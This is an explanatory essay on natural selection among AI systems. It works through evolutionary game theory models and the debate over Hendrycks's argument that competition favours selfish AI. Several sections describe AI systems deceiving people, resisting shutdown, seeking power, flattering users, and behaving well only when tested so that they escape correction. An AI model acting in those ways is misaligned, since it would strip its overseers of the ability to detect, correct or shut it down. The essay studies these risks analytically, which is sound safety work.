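# Natural selection among AI systems: how competition between agents could shape their goals

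## What natural selection requires and how it is modelled

Natural selection is the process by which some variants in a population become more common because their characteristics lead to more copies of them. Biologists developed the idea to explain how organisms change, but it also applies to things that are not alive. Songs, business routines and software vary too, and people copy some of them more than others. AI systems fit the description rather well. Developers release many versions, customers keep some and abandon others, and engineers build each new version from parts of the last. Copying an AI system is also cheap. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of running copies. They list selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of interacting AI agents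 dangerous.

The concern is that a developer may intend an AI system to pursue one goal, while the systems that become most numerous pursue another because pursuing it led people to copy them. How likely this is depends on what varies among the systems, who copies them and on what grounds. Evolutionary theory has fairly precise tools for such questions, and most of them need only school algebra.

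### Three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different variants survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. A population evolves while all three hold. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls these conditions variation, differential fitness and retention, and argues that AI development meets them all.

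The third principle needs a small correction. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. If tall individuals have more children in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on reproduction after that. Offspring also only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the parents' generation. This matters for AI because a successor model is rarely an exact copy.

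Lewontin stressed how little the principles assume. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. They do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. The principles also apply to molecules. In one of his examples, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The variant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, and nobody would suppose that the molecule was trying to achieve it.

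Fitness is the rate at which others copy, keep or imitate a variant, compared with its rivals. Godfrey-Smith describes two types whose members each leave two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. Although their offspring counts are equal, the first type grows by a factor of 2 a day and the second by about 1.41, so the first soon makes up nearly the whole population. Removal alone is a borderline case. If a company retires its worst models and builds nothing new, the mix of models changes, but in Godfrey-Smith's view this is only part of natural selection until the survivors leave descendants.

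Natural selection does not require variation to be random. Variants can be designed, though Godfrey-Smith grants that selection may then explain less of the result. He also does not treat natural and artificial selection as different in kind, so when engineers and customers choose which AI systems survive, their choices count as selection. It is harder to determine whether those choices produce the traits they want.

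### What could play the part of the organism

The unit of selection is whatever competes and leaves copies, and in AI there are several candidates. The most literal is a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. A model family is a looser candidate, because each version reuses data, code and training methods from its predecessor and resembles it without being a duplicate. Prompts, the written instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales assistant, pass from user to user, and people edit them along the way. A strategy, or rule for choosing how to act towards others, can spread by imitation among agents that have little else in common. Developers' policies, such as how long to test a model before release, can also spread, since other firms may adopt a policy that seems to work.

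Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines replicators as things that produce copies of themselves, and an interactor as a cohesive whole whose interactions with its environment make some replicators more numerous than others. Genes are the standard example of replicators, and organisms of interactors. In AI, customers use a working agent that combines weights, a prompt and software tools. Their judgment of the whole agent affects how often each part spreads, so a mediocre prompt can do well because it comes with a good model.

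Units of selection can also nest inside one another, and selection at one level can oppose selection at the next. Lewontin reports a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle displaces the normal one inside the cell, but any mould left with only the abnormal kind dies. A company could face the same conflict if its most-copied sales prompt won orders every week but eventually led to legal action that ruined the company. A claim such as "selection favours deception" is therefore incomplete unless the unit of selection is specified.

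### Why goals spread only through behaviour

Customers, rivals and automated tests respond to what a system does. Its goal therefore affects its fitness only to the extent that it changes the system's behaviour, or how others treat the system once they learn of the goal. Suppose two trading agents both repay fair dealing with fair dealing, one because it aims at fairness and the other because it aims at profit and has worked out that cheats lose business. As long as they behave alike, users have no reason to copy one more than the other, so selection favours neither. The difference between them shows only when their goals call for different actions, for instance in a deal with a partner who will never come back.

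A system can spread without wanting to, as the RNA did, and a system that wanted to multiply but did its job badly would soon disappear. Copying a file of weights copies everything in it, so a goal that has no effect in ordinary use may become common because the same file contains a useful skill. The fact that a goal is common therefore does not show that it helped the system spread. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) makes the same point in statistical terms. A correlation between a trait and fitness does not establish causation, since the trait may cause the success, the success may cause the trait, or a third factor may cause both.

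### The Price equation

George Price published in 1970 a general way to separate selection from everything else that changes a population. Let z be any trait that one can measure and w an individual's fitness, and let a bar mark the average over the population. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the part of that change due to selection. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when there is neither tendency. The second term is the part due to transmission. Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its descendants, and E is the average of that difference over the population, weighted by fitness.

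Suppose a firm runs two customer-service prompts in equal numbers. Agents with prompt A pass 20 percent of conversations to a human and agents with prompt B pass 60 percent, so the average rate is 40 percent. The managers prefer A because it is cheaper, and they make three copies of it for every copy of B. Three quarters of the next generation then descends from A, and the average falls to 30 percent, so the selection term is −10 points. Now suppose the staff also edit each prompt when they copy it, and the edits raise its rate by 5 points. The transmission term is then +5 and the total change is −5, whereas edits that added 10 points would have left the average at 40 percent.

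Such standoffs show that Lewontin's conditions are only a rough recipe for evolutionary change and do not guarantee it. Godfrey-Smith cites a numerical example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which a trait varies, is strongly heritable and is associated with higher fitness, yet its average stays the same because offspring fall short of their parents by just enough to cancel the gain from selection. Biologists usually think of selection as improving a trait and faulty copying as degrading it; *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay. With AI the roles could be reversed. A market might favour a trait that the developer dislikes, while the developer trains each new version away from it, and the outcome would depend on whether the selection term or the transmission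 term is larger.

The biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield dismissed the Price equation as a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations once someone has matched descendants to ancestors, but replies that mathematics is full of useful identities. He values it for cleanly separating selection from the other causes of change. He also concedes that its abstract form does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds. The critics therefore have a point about forecasting, which also requires knowing why the managers prefer prompt A and whether they will continue to.

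### The replicator equation and the prisoner's dilemma

To follow a population over time one needs a model of where fitness comes from. John Maynard Smith and George Price supplied one in the 1970s by treating the payoff from a game as reproductive success, the founding step of evolutionary game theory. Its basic rule is the replicator equation, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write as

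dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

where xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, πᵢ is that type's payoff and π̄ is the average payoff of everyone. A type that earns more than the average gains share, and a type that earns less loses it. The factor xᵢ is there because a type needs existing members in order to leave copies: a type with no members stays at zero. The equation holds if individuals reproduce in proportion to payoff. It also holds if nobody reproduces and individuals imitate others who are doing better, with a probability proportional to the expected gain, which is the more natural reading for strategies and company policies.

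The game that researchers use most in this field is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. They might be two purchasing agents that can each keep or break an agreement. With the customary numbers, a player earns the following:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

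A player earns more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. These numbers are material payoffs, which means they determine how often others copy a strategy, regardless of what the player is trying to achieve.

Let a share x of a large population always cooperate and the rest always defect, and let pairs meet at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 3x on average. A defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 4x + 1. The cooperator is behind by 1 + x, and the replicator equation becomes

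dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so the share of cooperators shrinks from any starting point until none are left. At 90 percent cooperators, for example, a cooperator earns 2.7 and a defector 4.6. As the cooperators disappear, the population's average payoff keeps falling, from nearly 3 to 1. Selection increases the share of whichever strategy currently earns more, which can leave everyone worse off.

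Repetition changes the result. Let each pair now play ten rounds, and replace the cooperators with players of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats the partner's previous move. Two such players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. Two permanent defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector takes 5 in the first round and then 1 in each of the other nine, 14 in all, while the tit-for-tat player gets 0 and then nine times 1, which makes 9. With a share x of tit-for-tat players, they average 9 + 21x and defectors 10 + 4x. The difference is 17x − 1, so that

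dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1)

Tit-for-tat grows until it takes over if its share of the population is above 1/17, about 6 percent, and dies out if its share is below that. The threshold is low because tit-for-tat loses little from being exploited once and gains a lot from a long partnership with another reciprocator. This calculation assumes random meetings. With assortment, a tendency of like to meet like, the threshold would be even lower.

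### Evolutionary stability

Both ends of that scale are evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no small group with a different strategy can spread in a population where everyone else uses it. Rare newcomers almost always meet residents, so the test first compares payoffs against residents. Strategy A is stable if, for every alternative B, A earns more against A than B earns against A, or if those payoffs are equal and A earns more against B than B earns against itself.

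In a population of permanent defectors, each defector scores 10 against another defector, while a lone tit-for-tat player scores only 9 against them. Tit-for-tat players score 30 against each other, and a lone defector among them scores 14. Either strategy can therefore keep the other out once it is established, so which one a population plays depends on its history.

A strategy is stable only relative to the alternatives it is tested against, so a modeller who leaves one out can get the wrong answer. Unconditional cooperators among tit-for-tat players also earn 30 and tie on both parts of the test, so they can slowly become common, after which defectors can exploit them. A player who follows tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 against it, and so can invade. Once that strategy is common, a player who defects in the last two rounds can invade in turn, earning 30 against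 residents who earn 28 against each other.

### Small populations and luck

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, in which chance averages out. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) derives it from a process that replaces one individual at a time, in the limit where the population is large and selection is weak. There are at most a few dozen leading AI developers, and in a population that small, chance can decide the outcome.

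A common model for small numbers is imitation by pairwise comparison, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, set out. At each step the model draws two individuals at random, and one considers copying the other. If d is the amount by which the other's payoff exceeds its own, it copies with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

This is the Fermi rule, a formula borrowed from statistical physics. The intensity of selection, β, sets how much payoffs affect the decision. At β = 0 the decision is 50-50. For a payoff difference of 1, the better strategy is chosen 52 percent of the time at β = 0.1, 73 percent at β = 1 and practically always at β = 10. At any finite intensity, individuals sometimes copy someone who is doing worse.

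If no new variants arise, one type eventually takes over the whole population. A single mutant that is neither better nor worse than the rest has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N, because one of the N individuals will turn out to be the ancestor of everybody and each is equally likely to be that one. This 1/N is the baseline for comparing other mutants. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) stresses that even a beneficial mutant may fail. In the Moran process, where fitter individuals are more likely to leave a copy that replaces a random member, a mutant with a constant 10 percent advantage among 100 individuals takes over only about 9 times in 100, compared with 1 in 100 for a neutral one.

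Luck can also help the weaker type. Traulsen and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma among 20 players, with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the same order as above. Their formula gives a lone cooperator about a 1 in 280 chance of taking over when β is 0.01, compared with 1 in 20 for a neutral mutant. When β is 0.1, the cooperator's chance is almost zero.

How strictly payoffs govern copying can matter as much as the payoffs themselves, as the example of tit-for-tat shows. In a population that starts with one tit-for-tat player and 99 permanent defectors, with ten-round games as before and payoffs averaged over partners, tit-for-tat earns more than defection only once there are eight copies of it. Under the replicator equation, it can never reach that number. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, however, Traulsen and Hauert's general formula gives it about a 4.4 percent chance of taking over completely,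 more than four times the 1 percent chance it would have if payoffs had no effect on copying. With β = 1, the chance drops to about 0.4 percent, because stronger selection tends to eliminate the first few copies before there are enough of them to benefit from playing one another.

### What the models leave out

Individuals in these models copy whoever is doing well, without considering that a strategy might fail once everyone has adopted it. Developers can consider this, and so, to some degree, can AI agents. Traulsen and Hauert also point out that under the replicator equation and its relatives, a strategy that has died out never returns, whereas engineers can bring back an abandoned design or write one unlike any earlier system. The models also keep payoffs fixed while the population changes, an assumption that Traulsen and colleagues flag in their own work. This is a strong assumption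 for AI, because a new law, a cheaper chip or a scandal can change the payoffs within a month.

An evolutionary model describes what repeated copying would do to a mixture of strategies, and it may be a poor guide to how any one system behaves today. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial language models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each model against itself, and multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Under the replicator equation, scaling the payoffs changes only the speed of evolution. Under the Fermi rule, raising them is equivalent to raising β, and nearly the whole population ends up always defecting. The language models' cooperation rates instead shifted in different directions: Grok 4.20's ranged from 27 to 91 percent, while Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as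 the stakes rose. Taken together, the models played less like permanent defectors at high stakes, the opposite of the evolutionary forecast. This does not refute the forecast, because nobody in the experiment copied the winners or dropped the losers.

Anyone who claims that selection is shaping the goals of AI systems should therefore be able to say what varies, what people or machines copy, what determines success, and which goals or behaviours spread as a result. In the ten-round game, strategies vary, players copy strategies, the total score determines success, and reciprocity spreads if it starts above 1/17. For actual AI systems, each of the four can be hard to identify.

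## The argument that natural selection favours selfish AI

Selection will occur wherever Lewontin's conditions hold, but the conditions don't determine which traits will spread. In 2023 Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concluded that, if both premises hold, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He expects that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

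### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps to spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Altruistic behaviour helps to spread others' information at a cost to the agent's own. Neither definition depends on intent. For an AI system, the information would be its weights, its code or its design. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear.

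The definition is broad. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job often behaves selfishly in this sense, even if it has no concept of humans. So does a chatbot that begs its user not to turn it off, if users respond by keeping it. Some of this behaviour is an ordinary result of a product succeeding, so a further argument is needed to show that selfish AI is dangerous. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that selfishness does not entail power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent may spread its information better by giving resources to similar agents, or by sacrificing itself for them.

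### Why selection might dominate

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI systems even though developers design them, test them and decide which to release, because competition will constrain those decisions. He imagines a company whose staff at first check everything an AI system produces. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. After a year of successful advertisements, it stops giving detailed instructions and asks for a new campaign based on what has worked. Later the system gets a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to hand over this control lose business to those that do, and countries face the same pressure. Once AI systems build their own successors, people have even less influence over the next generation, and generations might follow one another within minutes.

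Hendrycks presents this as fiction, but he supports it with a trend. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models later acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step, developers accepted less understanding in return for better performance. This trend is decent evidence that competition can make developers give up a safety property, but weaker evidence that it makes AI systems selfish, since an opaque system may still do exactly what its users want.

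Hendrycks considers it settled that selection exists, but not how intense it will be. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies or countries compete hard.

### Why weaker constraints might win

The step from competition to selfishness depends largely on a claim about side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. A user might tell an agent to plan a marketing campaign and add "don't break the law". A less responsible company might change this to "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when doing so is profitable and unlikely to be detected. It may seldom do this, but it gains an advantage when it does. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better and that other companies will copy them. Since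 constraints vary and companies choose which agents to copy by their results, copying whole agents spreads weak constraints.

He expects deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown to spread in much the same way. If one system is easy to deactivate and another is so embedded in daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient, the second is more likely to still be in use a year later. An AI system can also gain users by only appearing useful, and people who train a system by rewarding answers they believe to be true will sometimes reward it for telling them what they want to hear.

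Having more options helps only an agent that uses them well. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $100,000 and the penalty for being caught is $1 million. The shortcut pays on average if the chance of being caught is below 10 percent. An agent that estimates the chance at 5 percent when it is really 20 percent will take the shortcut and lose its owner an average of $100,000 each time. An agent known for obeying the law may also win customers that the other agent would not. The advantage of a weak constraint therefore depends on how well the agent judges risks and on how strictly the law is enforced, which governments can change.

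### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry members of their group and ants that spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks accepts that altruism evolves, but he argues that the mechanisms behind it would not protect people from much more capable AI systems.

One mechanism for cooperation is reciprocity, which let tit-for-tat spread in the ten-round game. It works if a partner's future help is worth more than the gain from exploiting them now. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them. Hendrycks expects people to have similarly little to offer advanced AI systems, though these systems might well reciprocate among themselves. Reputation would not help much either, because a good reputation matters only among those whose help one may need.

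Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where b is what the recipient gains, c is what the helper loses and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so the recipient has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, which does not affect his point.) For a person and an AI system, r is practically zero. Hendrycks observes that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not want AI systems to treat them as people treat cows. Two copies of one model are as closely related as possible, so kin selection might make AI systems generous to one another at the expense of people.

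Selection between groups can favour members who make sacrifices for their group, as Darwin suggested of human tribes. But a group of people and AI systems would outcompete other groups only if the people contributed something. Otherwise, the AI systems would do better on their own. Groups whose members get along with each other can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are.

Hendrycks also considers whether a very intelligent system would reason its way to morality. For this to keep people safe, there would have to be moral truths that the system could discover, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the system would have to act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to rely on all of these conditions being met.

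The case against reciprocity and group selection assumes that AI systems no longer need people. They currently need people for electricity, chips, money and, above all, copying. Hendrycks grants that reciprocity makes sense as long as humans can benefit AIs, and most of his critics start from the period when AIs still need people.

### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks proposes using several defences together because he expects each to have weaknesses. Developers could train AI systems towards a mixture of values using a "moral parliament", in which simulated delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote, with each theory given delegates in proportion to its plausibility. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and inspect a network's internal workings for signs of deception. He wants internal checks because behavioural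 tests may only reward passing the test. Volkswagen, for example, fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

He also discusses an "AI Leviathan", an alliance in which cooperating AI systems and people would restrain any system that tries to seize power. It would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and its members might collude against humans. He ends the paper with three recommendations: support safety research, avoid giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and get companies and countries to cooperate to eliminate competitive pressure. The recommendation on rights matters for selection because people could no longer select against a system that had a right to continued existence.

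### Cowen's demand for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from several verbal arguments. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent. Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and that someone should build one for this case because the world is at stake.

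Cowen said that the argument should include two things. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some may want ruthless agents, but Cowen doubted that most would, since he did not look for ruthlessness in his own research assistants. Second, people can give AI systems principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average reward, economic theory allows for a contract that produces the best possible outcome, such as one that lets the agent keep all the profit in return for a fixed fee. A risk-averse agent will shirk to some extent, but if it shirks altogether, people may stop investing in it, and selection then works in people's favour.

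The first point is stronger because it identifies who does the copying. But it does not settle which traits selection will favour, and Cowen thought it unclear what pleasing people would mean over time. A system can please its users by flattering them. The contracts assume that the AI system values whatever the contract pays and that the employer can measure the results, which Hendrycks would dispute for systems that deceive. Cowen was asking for a model and did not offer one, but his two assumptions would be reasonable to include in one.

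### Dogs, lions and domestication

In a longer reply, *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, under which it doesn't matter who or what does the selecting, to show that natural selection applies to AI. But he predicts its results from examples such as lions and cuckoos, which evolved without anyone guiding the process.

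To separate the two, they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which can be pictured as a graph on which every evolving population is a point. The axes are features that make a process more or less typical of natural selection, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than on accident. Textbook cases of natural selection sit together in one corner. Empires are some distance from that corner because they grow and conquer but do not have clearly separate offspring. Most computer viruses are also some distance away because they spread without mutating.

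AI systems are also some distance from the corner of the graph. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so the lines of descent are tangled. Engineers make large changes on purpose, whereas organisms mostly change through small random variations. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that intelligent people choose among the variants according to their own preferences. This distance is a reason to distrust predictions based on lions, but it is little guide to which traits will be selected, and guided selection could produce harmful ones too. Boudry and Friederich's case for reassurance rests on domestication.

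Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only in part, because most choose their own mates. Dogs qualify, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This process satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated too, because people decide which of them to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not create GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

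Boudry (2025), who helped develop the analogy, acknowledges its limits in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument. He notes that after thousands of years of breeding, some dogs still bite and cattle still resist slaughter. Breeders had to work with animals that already had an instinct for self-preservation. He hopes developers can do better, because AI systems need not start with that instinct.

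An intelligent system might, however, work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arises. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. The charge of circularity seems too quick, because selection can start with systems that misbehave unobserved for any reason and does not have to create the first of them. Tests then remove the systems that misbehave openly and leave the others. Hendrycks compares this with human societies, which have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because many aggressive people behave well when they might be caught. Boudry and Friederich are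 right about the build-up, though, since a trait that escapes the tests can survive but must also bring some advantage to become more common than honesty.

They concede that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money would have gone feral, like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. They would expect many generations of such competition to produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. In *What Does AI Want?*, an essay prompted by his 2026 exchange with three scientists in the journal PNAS, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also grants that people may have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, as dog breeders did before anyone understood genetics.

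### Whether whole systems face selection

The engineer Eric Drexler raised a different objection in *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026). In nature, whole organisms live or die, and one that fails to preserve itself does not pass on its genes. In machine learning, he argues, selection acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures according to how well they perform a task. The training objective does not include the continued existence of any particular system. It can even be hard to say what the system is, since a single application may use dozens of models, each for a brief job. Training also uses each error to improve the weights, whereas a dead organism contributes nothing more.

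Drexler concludes that current methods do not produce survival drives by default, though he allows that systems can acquire something similar in other ways, such as by imitating the desire for life and power in the human writing they learn from. He too compares AI development to animal breeding, but he does not find the comparison comforting. He worries most that selection will make AI systems extremely good at pleasing people in ways that damage people's judgement and independence, as social media has done by maximising engagement.

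This is a good objection to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to survive. It is weaker against Hendrycks's argument, because his definition of selfishness doesn't require a system to want anything. Companies also keep or retire whole products, so if users cannot bear to lose a chatbot, its weights stay in use, whether or not survival played any part in its training. Drexler maintains that his opponents must show that all highly capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he need only show that some designs do not. To answer an argument from selection, he must also show that the steerable designs are the ones people copy, or at least that they do not lose ground to the rest.

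### Breeding for competitiveness

Hendrycks answered part of this in advance in his appendix, where he argues that the people nominally in control of AI often have little real choice, because they must select whatever keeps them competitive. Breeding an AI system to be competitive can just as well be called natural selection, and in that sense nearly all industrial AI development already works this way. A developer that breeds selfishness out of its systems may also make them less fit, while other developers keep building selfish ones. It may also be too late to breed out a trait once people depend on a system, much as nobody could now shut down the internet and rebuild it with better security.

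Boudry and Friederich think that the criteria by which people select matter, not the label. Competition also pushes a breeder who sells dogs to families to breed gentler dogs. They cite aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

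Competition between developers can thus favour gentle AI systems if buyers want gentleness and can recognise it. It can also favour unscrupulous systems if they bring profits and buyers cannot see the unscrupulousness or do not suffer from it. Experiments on commercial pressure can help establish which case is more common. Even if unscrupulous systems have an advantage, they need not take over, because developers can correct them.

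### A small model of selection against correction

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from none of these authors. Suppose that AI systems are either scrupulous or unscrupulous, and that people copy the unscrupulous ones 1.2 times as often. After each round of copying, developers find a fraction m of the unscrupulous systems and make them scrupulous. If the unscrupulous share is x in one generation, the share in the next is

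x′ = (1 − m) · 1.2x / (1 + 0.2x)

The fraction gives the share after copying, when there are 1.2x unscrupulous systems out of a total of 1.2x + (1 − x), or 1 + 0.2x. The factor (1 − m) accounts for the correction. The share stops changing when x′ equals x, which requires 1 + 0.2x = 1.2(1 − m), and so

x = 1 − 6m

| Unscrupulous systems that developers correct per generation (m) | Unscrupulous share in the long run |
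|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 1/6 (16.7%) or more | 0% |

With m at 10 percent, the share of selfish systems settles at 40 percent. In each generation, copying raises the share to 44.4 percent and correction brings it back to 40. These two changes are the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation, equal in size and opposite in sign. To hold the share steady, developers have to correct 4.4 percent of all systems in every generation. If they stop, the share climbs towards 100 percent.

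Unscrupulous systems approach 40 percent slowly. Starting from 1 percent, they take about 48 generations to reach 20 percent. That would be 24 years if each generation were a new model released every six months, and less than a year if each were a weekly revision of a prompt. The larger their advantage, the more correction is needed to eliminate them. If people copied unscrupulous systems only 1.05 times as often as other systems, correcting 5 percent of them in every generation would be enough, but if people copied them twice as often, developers would have to correct half.

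Boudry and Friederich expect m to be high, because people control which systems get copied and can remove bad ones. They also doubt that the advantage exists. If customers prefer scrupulous systems, the factor of 1.2 falls below 1 and unscrupulous ones disappear even with m at zero. AI Prospects gives a reason to expect a high m for any fault that shows up in training, since training changes the weights directly. Hendrycks expects a lasting advantage and a low m. He also has reason to think m will differ between systems. If developers correct 20 percent of the openly unscrupulous systems but none of the unscrupulous ones that behave well when tested, the open kind dies out and the concealed kind takes over, even though developers corrected more than a sixth of the unscrupulous systems they could detect.

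### Who pays for correction

Using a single m for the whole industry also hides differences between firms. Suppose that firm A corrects 20 percent of its unscrupulous systems in each generation and has none left, while firm B corrects none and has only unscrupulous ones. Each starts with half of the market. The average rate of correction is then 10 percent, for which the formula would predict that unscrupulous systems make up 40 percent of the total in the long run. But A's corrections don't affect B's systems, which people copy 1.2 times as often as A's. After ten generations, B's systems make up 86 percent of the total, and their share is still rising towards 100 percent. Firm A also has to pay for its tests, which puts it further behind.

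Hendrycks has this situation in mind when he says that a developer's power to breed out selfishness may be "impotent within a competitive environment". If a regulator makes both firms correct 20 percent, neither gains by neglecting correction, and unscrupulous systems decline by about 4 percent a generation once they are rare. Liability law could have the same effect by making unscrupulous systems so expensive for their owners that people no longer copy them more often than scrupulous ones.

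Both sides cite aviation. Hendrycks credits regulation with an unprecedented level of safety, including a 95 percent fall in American commercial aviation deaths over twenty years, and wants similar rules for AI. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but they too give part of the credit to national and international regulation. Boudry also blames "draconian regulations" for making nuclear reactors slow and costly to build. Neither industry is good evidence that competition alone will produce a high m, because in both the state made every firm bear much of the cost of safety.

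AI may be harder to regulate this way. A nuclear inspector knows which failures to look for, such as a loss of coolant that leads to a meltdown. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems can cause harm in many more ways, some of which nobody has thought of yet, and that engineers understand their inner workings much less well than a reactor's. They still see no reason why these problems should favour selfishness in particular. In the model, however, both problems lower m, because developers cannot correct faults they do not know how to find.

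## Evolvable AI and the evidence from digital organisms

Researchers have run populations of self-copying programs for more than thirty years, so there is some direct evidence of what competition does to software. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels draw on this work in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current techniques, and they expect such systems could become dangerous well before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

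### What makes AI evolvable

Müller and his co-authors call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Researchers already evolve some of these on purpose. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, mentions Promptbreeder, which improves prompts through repeated variation and selection. Another example, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

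AI could evolve much faster than organisms because it can inherit acquired traits, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he builds at work. If an AI agent finds a better way to do its job, it or its developers can save the method in its prompt, memory or weights, and every later copy will start with it. In the Price equation, such an improvement belongs to the transmission term.

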